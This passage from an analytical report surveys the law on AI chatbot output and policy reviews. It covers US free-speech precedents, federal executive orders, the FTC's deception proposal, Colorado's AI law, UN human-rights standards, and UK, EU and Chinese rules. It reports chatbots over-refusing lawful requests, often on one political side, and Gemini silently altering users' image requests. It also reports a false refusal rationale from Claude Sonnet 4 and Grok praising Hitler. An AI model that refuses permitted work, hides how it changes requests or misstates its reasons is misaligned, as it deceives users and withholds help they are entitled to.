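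Kagan distinguished both cases in *Moody* because neither the shopping centre nor the law schools were putting together an expressive product. A chatbot composes the essay itself, so it is even less like a shopping centre than a social media feed is. But the developer's position weakens the more the output is treated as the user's own speech. If the model is only the user's pen, a law requiring it to write for everyone doesn't make its manufacturer say anything. A defender of free speech who opposes a compulsory filter by arguing that the user is the author may therefore find the same argument used to justify requiring the model to help.

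The other main precedent concerns broadcasting. In 1969, the Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine, which required radio and television stations to cover both sides of public controversies. It reasoned that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies available. The Court has declined to extend this reasoning to newspapers or the internet. A few companies may dominate chatbots, but no physical limit prevents others from entering the market.

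### Google's images and the government's own chatbots

In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and some of the results showed black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniform. Requests for popes or America's founders produced similar results. Within days, Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Gemini did not tell users that it was changing their requests in this way. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

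President Trump cited an episode matching this one, without naming Google, in Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". Russell Vought, the White House budget director, set out the principles and how to apply them in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The first is truth-seeking, which includes accuracy about history and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

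Every new contract for a language model must include these principles. At a minimum, the seller must give the agency its acceptable use policy, technical documentation, user guides and a way to complain about biased answers. An agency may also ask for the system prompt, the results of tests with politically matched prompts, and a description of what the model's filters block. The agency should make some of these terms material to payment, so that it can cancel the contract if the seller refuses to fix a violation. The memorandum covers agencies' own use of models, not their regulation of how others use them. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

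The government has much more freedom as a buyer because it is choosing a tool for its own staff. A tax office may want a chatbot that doesn't discuss abortion, and that choice doesn't limit what anyone outside the office can read. Even the three advocacy groups that object to most of the administration's policy on AI bias concede that the order may be lawful as applied to models the government buys.

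But the government can't use a contract to control everything else the seller says. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Congress could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't use the money to make the groups profess a belief. By the same reasoning, an agency may insist on a neutral chatbot for its employees, but it would have a much weaker legal case for refusing to deal with a company because the version sold to the public was too progressive.

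This legal distinction is harder to maintain in engineering, because training a large model twice is expensive and a developer might give everyone the version that satisfies the government. The developer could instead keep one model and add a separate system prompt for federal customers, which the memorandum would allow. A side effect on ordinary users wouldn't by itself make the purchasing rule unconstitutional, but it gives the public a reason to care about what the rule requires.

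The order's idea of neutrality is one-sided. Its examples of objectionable ideas include critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, but nothing comparable from the right. That list would be strong evidence of viewpoint discrimination in a law that applied to the public, though it probably doesn't invalidate a purchasing rule. Still, an agency that wanted neutral answers would do better to apply the order's two principles and ignore the list.

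### The FTC's theory of deception

The 2025 order said that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market. But less than five months later, in December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices deceptive business practices, to explain how federal law might override state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

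The FTC (2026) responded on 1 July 2026 by proposing a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy", which its commissioners had approved for public comment by two votes to none. A policy statement explains to companies how the agency interprets an existing law, without creating a new offence. The law in this case is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices.

According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their systems try to accurately provide what users ask for, and that users reasonably believe this. On this reasoning, a company misleads users if it trains its model to pursue some other aim without saying so. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to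 correct supposed "historical injustices".

The FTC does not treat ordinary errors, such as a model inventing a court case because the technology is unreliable, as deception unless the company has misrepresented how often they happen. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently and persistently enough to change what users expect, which a sentence buried in the terms of service would not do.

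This theory fits hidden filtering much better than open refusal. If a company has promised complete and faithful answers, but its model leaves a serious accusation out of a biography or changes the soldiers' race in a picture without telling the user, the company has arguably sold something other than what it advertised. An open refusal could also deceive if its stated reason were false, like Claude Sonnet 4's statement that it treated every country's leaders alike.

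The FTC's proposal goes well beyond cases like these. Under it, companies might break the law by training chatbots to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups, according to the Reuters report *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026). The theory also requires some idea of what the accurate answer would have been, which is easy for the colour of a soldier's uniform but impossible for an essay on whether the country should pay reparations. Missouri's attorney general had already gone wrong in this way in July 2025, when he demanded documents from four AI companies because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, a ranking that has no correct order.

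### More than 300 comments

The proposal drew over 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. The America First Legal Foundation, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, asked the FTC to adopt it in full. The group argued that OpenAI and Anthropic present progressive values as neutral truth, which a reasonable buyer of a product advertised as reliable would not expect. This is the best argument for the proposal because it concerns a gap between what a company promises and what it sells. But to win, the agency would need evidence of what buyers expect, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that the proposal cites no survey and no complaints.

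The three groups also note that the companies don't all promise the same thing. The FTC's footnotes quote xAI advertising Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered", and Anthropic describing Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Someone choosing between them has some notice that their priorities differ. Researchers at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also told the agency that most models already come with disclosures about their answers.

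The constitutional objection depends on what the FTC would be regulating. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertisements, and the agency has penalised AI companies for them. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation approve of those cases, which included one against DoNotPay over its claim that a chatbot could replace a lawyer. In an ordinary case, the company has to stop making the false claim. Under the proposal, a company would have to change its model's answers or announce its ideological aims, and the agency would judge afterwards whether it had done enough.

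The groups ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency would declare that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed slant must change its coverage or print a prominent warning. Courts would surely reject that. The FTC could answer that readers expect newspapers to have political leanings but expect software to follow instructions. That claim is testable, and if true, it would support a case against a particular false promise, but it wouldn't let officials decide which answers about history or gender were ideological.

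The groups' claim that the proposal is a prior restraint is less convincing. The FTC would bring a case after a product was on the market, and nobody would need its approval first. A closer comparison is Rhode Island's letters to book distributors in *Bantam Books*, since an official warning can make a company cautious before any case begins.

The agency's choice of examples gives critics another reason to suspect its motives. CyberScoop found more than half a dozen footnotes mentioning Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration over military uses of its models, many of them as examples of ideological bias. The proposal doesn't discuss Elon Musk's interventions in Grok, though a company that promised political neutrality while changing its system prompt after the owner's complaints would seem to fit the theory unusually well. David Inserra, Jennifer Huddleston and Juan Londoño of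 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the agency was judging accuracy in politics as it would claims about dietary supplements. Many commenters also worried that a later administration would use the same power to enforce its own politics, perhaps on climate or vaccines.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Michael Lawler, a Republican, asked in a letter for an exception for work to prevent discrimination. Without one, fixing a model that rates identical job applications differently because of the applicants' names could look like an ideological distortion under a broad reading of the proposal.

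The proposal has not taken effect. The official record of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed it as proposed at the end of August, a month after comments closed, and no final version appears to have been issued since. Section 5 already applies, so the agency could bring a deception case without finalizing the statement, but either way it would have to persuade a court of the theory.

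### Making developers say what they filter

Even if the government cannot choose a chatbot's answers, it may be able to make the developer disclose some facts about them. The Supreme Court has allowed laws that require businesses to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think a requirement to publish system prompts might meet this standard, because the text already exists and publishing it doesn't force a company to admit to an ideology. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants favoured some disclosure of these prompts. Executive Order 14319 lets sellers meet its neutrality principle partly by disclosing system prompts.

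A rule that required companies to make more judgements would be at greater legal risk. California once required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that those provisions probably violated the First Amendment, because they made companies state positions on controversial questions. A law that required a developer to publish its refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts would fall in between. The rate is a fact, but it would depend heavily on contestable judgements about which prompts to include and what counts as a refusal.

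Disclosure also has technical limits. A developer could publish its entire system prompt without disclosing the main cause of its model's refusals, because the prompt doesn't show what human raters penalised during training.

### Colorado's law and xAI's suit

Both Executive Order 14365 and the FTC's proposal single out Colorado, whose legislature passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems. That law never took effect, but a replacement, SB 26-189, will on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The new law applies to systems that process personal data and materially influence important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, housing, loans, insurance or health care. If such a decision goes against someone, the business must explain in plain language what part the system played.

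Hardly any of this concerns controversial essays, since a chatbot that writes a post about transgender athletes isn't making a decision about someone's mortgage. The FTC worries that developers may still be liable when customers use their products to discriminate, and will alter their models' answers to protect themselves. That could happen. But the agency also says that disclosure can cure deception, so a company could presumably satisfy both governments by complying with Colorado's law and telling users what it had changed. If so, there is no direct conflict for federal law to resolve. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC might then argue that the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. That test is looser, and the argument is untried here.

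xAI brought a First Amendment challenge to the original law in April 2026, and the federal government joined the case on its side. Together with Colorado's attorney general, they soon asked the court to suspend the deadlines in the case, because the legislature might rewrite the law. On 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the case. It told xAI to ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the old law or any replacement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order also shields alleged violations from penalties and investigation until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

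It is unclear whether this protection covers the new law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, writes that enforcement is suspended and that the January date is uncertain. Zweifel-Keegan, writing in late November, treats the date as firm. The part of the order about xAI's motion mentions replacement legislation, but the law firm Baker McKenzie describes the ban on investigations as applying to the old law, the Colorado AI Act. A cautious company would prepare for January.

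Colorado's rules are nearly ready. The state's attorney general published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. He has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied that this promise doesn't bind him. On the Chamber's behalf, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for a grace period of at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The Chamber expects those rules only shortly before the law takes effect. If they arrive in late December, xAI's motion will be due in late January, and a judge may then have to consider how far the First Amendment protects a system that ranks job applicants. A ruling on that wouldn't settle what the government can do about essays, because a score that an employer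 uses to reject someone is much easier to treat as conduct than an essay is.

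## What do human rights law and other countries' rules say?

Most countries let their governments restrict more speech than the First Amendment allows, and chatbots made in California have users in many of them. The nearest thing to a common standard is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966 and that more than 170 states have joined. The United States ratified it in 1992, while China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified.

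### Article 19 and its three-part test

Article 19 of the Covenant protects opinions absolutely, so no government may punish someone for what they think. It also protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, so a chatbot's user has an interest in getting an answer as well as in publishing one. The main guide to the article is *General comment No. 34* (2011) by the UN Human Rights Committee, the panel of experts that monitors the treaty. The Committee reads the article as covering even deeply offensive expression.

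Governments may restrict expression, but only if the restriction passes all three parts of a test:

1. **Legality:** a public law sets out the restriction precisely enough for people to know what they may say, and doesn't leave officials free to decide as they like.
2. **Legitimate aim:** the restriction protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals. No other aim counts.
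3. **Necessity and proportionality:** the restriction works, intrudes less than any other measure that would work, and does not cost more than it protects. The government has to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat.

Two Canadian cases show how the third part works. The Committee rejected Quebec's restrictions on commercial signs in languages other than French because the province could have protected French in other ways. But it accepted a school district's decision to move a teacher to a job outside the classroom after he published material hostile to a religious community, because the district had to protect the children of that faith.

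Under human rights law, offence alone rarely justifies restricting speech. The UN Human Rights Committee objects to laws against insulting monarchs and flags, to most blasphemy laws, and to general bans on mistaken opinions about history. A government that ordered chatbots to refuse satirical poems about its king would therefore violate the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Covenant allows limits that protect public morals, but the Committee holds that these can't be based on a single tradition.

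The test still permits some restrictions that American courts would strike down. In 1996 the Committee found that France had not violated Article 19 by convicting Robert Faurisson, an academic who denied that the Nazis had used gas chambers to kill Jews. It reasoned that his statements could strengthen antisemitism, which threatened the rights of others.

### Hatred and the Rabat Plan

Article 20 goes further and requires states to outlaw the promotion of national, racial or religious hatred when it incites discrimination, hostility or violence. These laws must still pass the three-part test. The United States accepted Article 20 only on condition that it would not have to restrict speech its Constitution protects.

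Because the two articles pull in different directions, about 45 experts met under UN auspices and in October 2012 agreed on guidance called the Rabat Plan of Action, after the Moroccan capital. It appears in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), from the UN's human rights office. The plan sorts hateful expression into three classes:

- speech that is a crime
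- speech that is not a crime but may justify a civil suit or an administrative penalty
- speech that justifies no legal penalty but still raises concerns about tolerance, civility and respect for others' rights

Under the plan, a court deciding whether speech is a crime would consider the social and political context, the speaker's standing and intent, the content and form of the speech, how far it spread, and how likely it was to cause harm. Recklessness would not be enough to convict. The experts also wanted the law to protect believers rather than beliefs, and noted that vague laws against incitement are often used against the minorities they should protect.

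Much of what this report calls controversial but lawful content belongs in the last class or outside the scheme. An essay arguing that Islam is false isn't hateful expression. A sneering but lawful post about Muslims raises concerns that the experts would address through education and public criticism.

The six factors are hard to apply to chatbots. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) argue that the spread of a statement is less worrying with a chatbot than on social media. That is right when only one person reads the answer, but not when Grok replies in a public thread or a user asks for text to post. A court assessing the speaker's standing and intent would usually have to look at the user instead of the model.

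### What the UN asks of companies

Only states can join the Covenant, but the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) also address companies. They cover the state's duty to protect human rights, companies' responsibility to respect them, and remedies for people whose rights have been violated. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of member states, endorsed the principles unanimously, but they are not a treaty and no court can enforce them against OpenAI.

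Under the principles, a company should respect human rights wherever it operates, even if local law requires less. When local law conflicts with those rights, the company should look for ways to honour them anyway (Principle 23). Principle 19 extends the company's responsibility to harm linked to it through business relationships. The Oversight Board applies this to developers whose customers build products on their models. If a model won't criticise a government, a bank's assistant or a writing app built on it may not either, and the Board thinks the developer should help those customers understand why.

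### Eight usage policies

In mid-2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues applied the three-part test to eight companies' published rules on hate speech and disinformation. They accepted a detailed public policy in place of a law.

To judge legality, they checked whether a hate speech rule named the groups it protects, the harm behind it, the kinds of speech it bans, and any exemptions, such as one for journalists. A disinformation rule had to define the term and name the harm. The second part of the test required the company to state which of Article 19's aims each rule served. The third required it to show that it had considered other tools, chosen the least intrusive one, and checked that it worked.

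| Company | Lists protected groups | Specifies kinds of hate speech | Defines disinformation | Names a legitimate aim | Addresses necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
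| OpenAI | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | No such rule | No such rule | No such rule | No such rule | No such rule |

No company with such rules passed the whole test. None adequately explained the harm its rules were meant to prevent, and none exempted journalists or researchers clearly enough. DeepSeek banned content that was "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar", so a user couldn't know in advance whether a rude joke about a politician would break the rules.

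The four companies that got credit for necessity were graded generously. They had not justified their rules in the policies themselves, but had reported elsewhere that they were trying to reduce refusals. Meta, for example, said that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for an earlier model. That shows Meta was trying to refuse less, but not that its ban on hate speech was the least intrusive way to prevent an injury.

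xAI scored highest for its terms and policies, with 11 points out of 16, while Anthropic came second with 7. A test of restrictions will favour a company that has hardly any. But in July 2025, shortly after the researchers collected the policies, xAI's chatbot was praising Hitler in public. Article 20 requires states to act against incitement, so a company with no rule on hatred isn't necessarily the one that best respects human rights.

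### The wording in late 2026

Several of these policies have changed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, no longer mention hate speech, misinformation or disinformation. They ban defamation, deceit, impersonation and "hate-based violence", the last of which is closer to Article 20. OpenAI gives a short reason for most groups of bans, such as a right to "safety and security". That is nearer to a legitimate aim than anything the reviewers found, though the same reason covers a ban on real-money gambling. OpenAI lets users appeal against its enforcement.

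However, OpenAI also has a Model Spec, which bars its models from demeaning protected groups. A review of usage policies alone can therefore miss the rule that caused a refusal, such as when ChatGPT refuses to write a lawful but bigoted joke. OpenAI publishes both documents, which helps with legality.

The stated purpose of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in late November 2026, is to prevent "real-world harm". Its list of protected characteristics no longer ends with "any other identifying trait", but the list is still open-ended because it now begins with "including". The policy still doesn't define "hateful behavior". It also bans creating false information about science, whether or not the user intends to deceive anyone. Read literally, this forbids a student from asking for the best case that the earth is flat. An exception for disclosed parody, satire and fiction appears only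 in the item on impersonation.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) predates the review and has not changed since. It bans "hatred or hate speech" without defining either term. It also bans "the insulting of others", which would cover most political satire. Google may make exceptions for education or art, or where the benefits outweigh the harm, but users can't tell when it will. In practice, its models are more permissive. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every satirical poem about a leader that the Oversight Board requested.

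xAI's rules now appear under the name SpaceXSI. An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, told users to "respect guardrails and don't mislead". Among other things, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* now prohibits content that is illegal "in the relevant jurisdiction", without making plain in that clause which jurisdiction is relevant when a user in one country writes about the king of another.

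OpenAI's ban on campaigning is the most precise rule on political speech. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to write its emails, texts or posts to voters, even if a human checks each one.

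This rule does fairly well on legality because it comes with examples, although "scaled" is vague. A volunteer who wants one post about a local ballot measure can't be sure whether the rule allows it. OpenAI's stated aim is to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. That aim isn't on Article 19's list, but OpenAI could restate it as protecting the right to vote freely.

OpenAI's rule is weakest on necessity, because the company could limit how many campaign messages an account produces, or require labels, before refusing to write them. The UN Human Rights Committee has criticised governments for banning door-to-door canvassing and for limiting the leaflets that campaigns may distribute. But OpenAI is not a government, campaigns can still write their own emails, and the rule treats all parties alike.

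### A test built for states

A company could object that these standards don't suit a business that makes a product. A government that bans an essay can jail its author and should have to prove that the ban is necessary, but a developer that declines to write the essay only withholds help. The UN Human Rights Committee recognises people's freedom not to express an opinion, and the developer may have a similar freedom. Article 19's list of aims also leaves out ordinary business reasons, yet a children's publisher can turn down a gory novel without proving that it threatens public order.

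To apply the test, someone must also be able to examine each restriction. The Committee wants governments to show the precise threat "in specific and individualized fashion", which no developer could do for millions of refusals a day. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues concede that companies aren't legally bound by human rights law, and that nobody is sure how it applies to private, back-and-forth conversations.

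They still prefer human rights law to the alternatives. The First Amendment protects speech that is illegal in many other democracies, so it can't serve as a worldwide standard. They also cite Irene Khan, the UN's expert on freedom of expression, who argues that a company whose rules are based on human rights can better resist governments that demand the removal of legitimate speech. A company that has always refused whatever might embarrass it has little basis for objecting when a government asks it to refuse more.

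Under the Covenant, the Committee also expects states to protect people from private acts that impair free expression, to the extent that the right can apply between private parties. States should also prevent media companies from becoming so dominant that they reduce the diversity of views. A developer with hundreds of millions of users is more like a dominant media company than a children's publisher.

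The objection is strongest against the list of aims, because a company can fairly have aims that a state can't, such as keeping its product pleasant to use, provided it admits to them. It is weakest against legality, because a company can easily write rules that people can understand. The necessity requirement also transfers reasonably well if the company applies it to each rule rather than each refusal, and asks whether a warning, a correction or a narrower rule would have prevented the same injury.

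### Britain drops "legal but harmful"

The United Kingdom nearly made companies deal with lawful speech that harms adults. The Online Safety Bill that the government introduced in March 2022 would have required the largest platforms to assess the risk to adults from certain kinds of legal content and state in their terms how they would treat it. Ministers would have listed those kinds of content later. Platforms could have left the material up, but critics argued that a company facing large fines, and a regulator that had called the material harmful, would usually take it down.

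In November 2022 the government removed those duties. The Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, requires platforms to act against illegal content and the biggest ones to enforce their own terms consistently. The biggest platforms must also give adults optional tools to see less of some lawful material, such as content that promotes eating disorders or abuses people for their race or religion. The Act still includes duties to keep some lawful content from children.

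The UK Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for social media and search engines. In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, said the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with other users on the service, or if it searches multiple websites. A chatbot that only used its training to answer one person could fall outside the Act. After Grok produced sexualised images of real women and children, the government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

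Those duties don't cover lawful essays, but they may affect them indirectly. Stirring up racial hatred is a crime in British law. A provider must decide whether it has reasonable grounds to infer that content is criminal, including that the necessary state of mind was present. For text from a bot, the Act defines this as the state of mind of whoever may be assumed to control the bot. A developer unsure how a court would apply that rule to a user's request has a reason to refuse borderline posts about immigration as well as criminal ones.

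### Europe's duty to assess risks

The EU's Digital Services Act relies on other laws to define illegal content. It places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Since lawful speech can affect an election, the duty extends beyond illegal content. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

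The same law lists harm to freedom of expression among the risks, and companies must consider people's fundamental rights when they choose a remedy. A chatbot that refused all questions about candidates might reduce the risk of false claims about elections but harm freedom of expression. The scheme's weakness is that regulators and journalists notice false answers far more easily than missing ones, so a cautious company has reason to worry more about false answers.

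Some chatbots are already subject to these duties because they are part of a designated service. Grok is built into X, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding it. A standalone chatbot is subject to them only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, nearly three times the threshold, and the Commission began considering whether ChatGPT qualified as a very large search engine. Designation would be complicated because ChatGPT looks much like a search engine when it searches the web, but not when it answers from training alone.

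The Act also makes part of the human rights test legally binding. Platforms must explain their restrictions on users' content and apply them proportionately, with regard for free expression. However, this provision covers information that users supply, which clearly includes prompts but may not include the model's answers.

### China's 2023 measures

China bans much opinion that is lawful in other countries. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. They also ban ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, which many other countries restrict too. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

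A technical standard from February 2024 set numerical requirements for this. A developer has to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second requirement limits over-refusal, but it also means a developer can't comply by having the model avoid politics. The model has to discuss China's political system in terms the authorities accept, which encourages soft suppression.

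These rules would fail the three-part test. "Damages the country's image" is too vague to guide anyone, and protecting a country's image is not one of the aims for which Article 19 allows restrictions. The Committee also holds that governments may never penalise a publisher merely for criticising them or their political system.

### One country's rules, another country's users

The Chinese measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't require DeepSeek to refuse a question from a user in France. But a developer that trains one model for everybody builds the restriction into it, so the user in France gets the same refusal.

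American models can carry foreign restrictions too. The models that the Oversight Board tested were more reluctant to criticise repressive governments, although the Board sent its requests from Australia to models hosted mainly in the United States. In a refusal, Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, but that law does not bind an Australian who wants a flyer for a protest in Sydney. If Australia imposed this refusal, the restriction would fail the first part of the test. Even within Thailand, the law is of a kind that the Committee criticises.

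The Board calls this "censorship-by-proxy", while accepting that nobody may have intended it. It also found that models advised against protesting more often under restrictive governments, usually because of the danger. That is harder to criticise, since protesting is more dangerous in Riyadh than in London. A warning leaves the decision to the user, whereas refusing to write the flyer takes away some of her means of protest.

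Social media companies have long been able to comply with such laws more narrowly, by blocking a post only in the country that bans it. A developer can do something similar with a filter that depends on the user's location, but not with a refusal trained into a single model used worldwide. The Oversight Board therefore wants developers to look for restrictions that models picked up by accident, publish governments' demands, and tell users which country's rule affected an answer.

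American rules also affect users in other countries. Drawings of naked adults are legal in most of Europe, but Anthropic's ban on sexually explicit content still applies to a European who asks Claude for an erotic story. A model could also write Holocaust denial for a user in Germany, where publishing it is a crime, because its developer considered only American law. Varying answers by country would solve the German problem, but it can also help a repressive government. A Thai user would be refused the poem about the king that an Australian could still get, and under Principle 23 the developer should look for a lawful way to give it to both.

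## Do AI filters fall more heavily on one political side?

American conservatives often complain that chatbots silence them more than they silence liberals, and the Trump administration's rules on "woke AI" rest on much the same assumption. Counting refusals can't show whether a developer treats the two sides differently, because one side may break the rules more often. Suppose that 10% of requests from side A and 5% of those from side B break a rule, and that the model refuses 90% of violations from either side. It will then refuse 9% of side A's requests and 4.5% of side B's, even though the developer enforces the rule evenly.

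Equal refusal rates don't prove fairness either, and the 9% and 4.5% could also come from a filter that makes mistakes against one side.

| | Requests that break the rule | Of those, refused | Permitted requests refused by mistake | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even enforcement | A 10%, B 5% | A 90%, B 90% | None | A 9%, B 4.5% |
| Leniency towards A | A 10%, B 5% | A 45%, B 90% | None | A 4.5%, B 4.5% |
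| Mistakes against A | A 5%, B 5% | A 90%, B 90% | A 4.7%, B none | A 9%, B 4.5% |

Someone who sees only the last column can't tell the first case from the third, and might mistake the second for perfect fairness. The rule itself may also be one-sided, even if it is enforced equally, because it may ban something that only side A says.

### Suspensions on Twitter

Researchers first encountered this problem on social media. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang et al., 2024) studied 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 American election, half using #Trump2020 and half using #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second.

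The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites, based on ratings of 60 sites by eight professional fact-checkers. Conservatives might distrust fact-checkers, so the researchers also had politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate the sites, and the result was the same. MIT Sloan reports that the result held even when only Republicans rated the sites.

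A neutral rule against sharing unreliable news would therefore have affected Trump's supporters more. That doesn't show that Twitter suspended any particular account under such a rule, and Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, accepts that the data can't rule out bias. The sample also wasn't representative of Americans. But the research does show that unequal suspensions alone don't prove the company was biased.

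Later evidence comes from X's Community Notes, which relies on users rather than fact-checkers. A correction appears on a post only if users with differing views agree that it is helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that these notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

A platform can also favour a side through what it promotes. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) used a long-running experiment in which Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranking algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Researchers quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Scientists respond to FTC inquiry into tech censorship* also say that recommendation algorithms tend to reward right-leaning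 content. So Twitter may have suspended more conservatives while showing conservative politicians to more people, and a count of suspensions would not include that added exposure.

### Agreeing on the facts

Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tested whether partisans disagree about removing content only because they disagree about what is true. If so, better fact-checking might end the argument. In the summer of 2021, they showed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans two false headlines each, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other, and told them that fact-checkers had found both false.

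Democrats wanted the company to remove a false headline 69% of the time, compared with 34% for Republicans. About two-thirds of Republicans called removal censorship, as did 29% of Democrats. Some respondents didn't believe the fact-checkers and rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate, but the gap between the parties was almost the same among people who agreed that a headline was false.

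Democrats were also somewhat less willing to remove false headlines that helped their own side (64%) than those that helped the other side (75%). Republicans' answers were the same whichever party benefited.

If an AI developer's raters were mostly Democrats, they would mark more false content for removal than a group of Republicans would, and slightly more of it from the right, even if every rater judged the facts correctly. No amount of filtering will look neutral to both parties, because they disagree about how much there should be. The survey covered social media posts, and these preferences may have changed since 2021.

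### One-sided refusals in early 2024

Conservatives had good reason to complain about the early chatbots. For *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, published in February 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama asked five chatbots for Facebook posts on both sides of nine disputes.

| Chatbot | Wrote both posts | Wrote only one | Refused both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs' chat | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
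| Gemini | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Pi (Inflection) | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

In all 13 cases where a chatbot wrote a post for only one side of an issue, it refused to write for the side more popular on the American right. Four chatbots would argue for including transgender women in women's tournaments but not against it, and the same four would argue against an abortion ban but not for one. Three would argue that COVID-19 had not leaked from a Chinese laboratory but not that it had. Gemini refused to argue against quotas for women, and ChatGPT refused to argue that systemic racism needs no new measures.

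The right lost in all thirteen cases, but the cases cover only five subjects, and the chatbots may have had similar training text and raters. The result is therefore weaker evidence than thirteen independent cases would be. If chance decided which side lost on each subject, the right would lose all five about once in 32 tries, so the result is still fairly strong evidence for so small a test.

A politically neutral rule against demeaning protected groups might block the post about athletes, and one against medical misinformation might block the post about the laboratory. Neither rule explains why a chatbot would argue against banning abortion but not in favor of a ban. Some of the refused opinions were also popular. In a 2023 Gallup poll that the researchers cite, 69% of Americans thought transgender athletes should play only on teams matching their birth gender. If the developers were filtering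 out controversy, they evidently weren't judging it by the reactions of a representative sample of Americans.

Claude 2 treated both sides equally because it wrote posts for neither. When the same think tank tested newer models in 2025, most of them wrote most of the posts. But a concern raised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* still applies. A program that openly refuses some outputs may also subtly slant the ones it produces.

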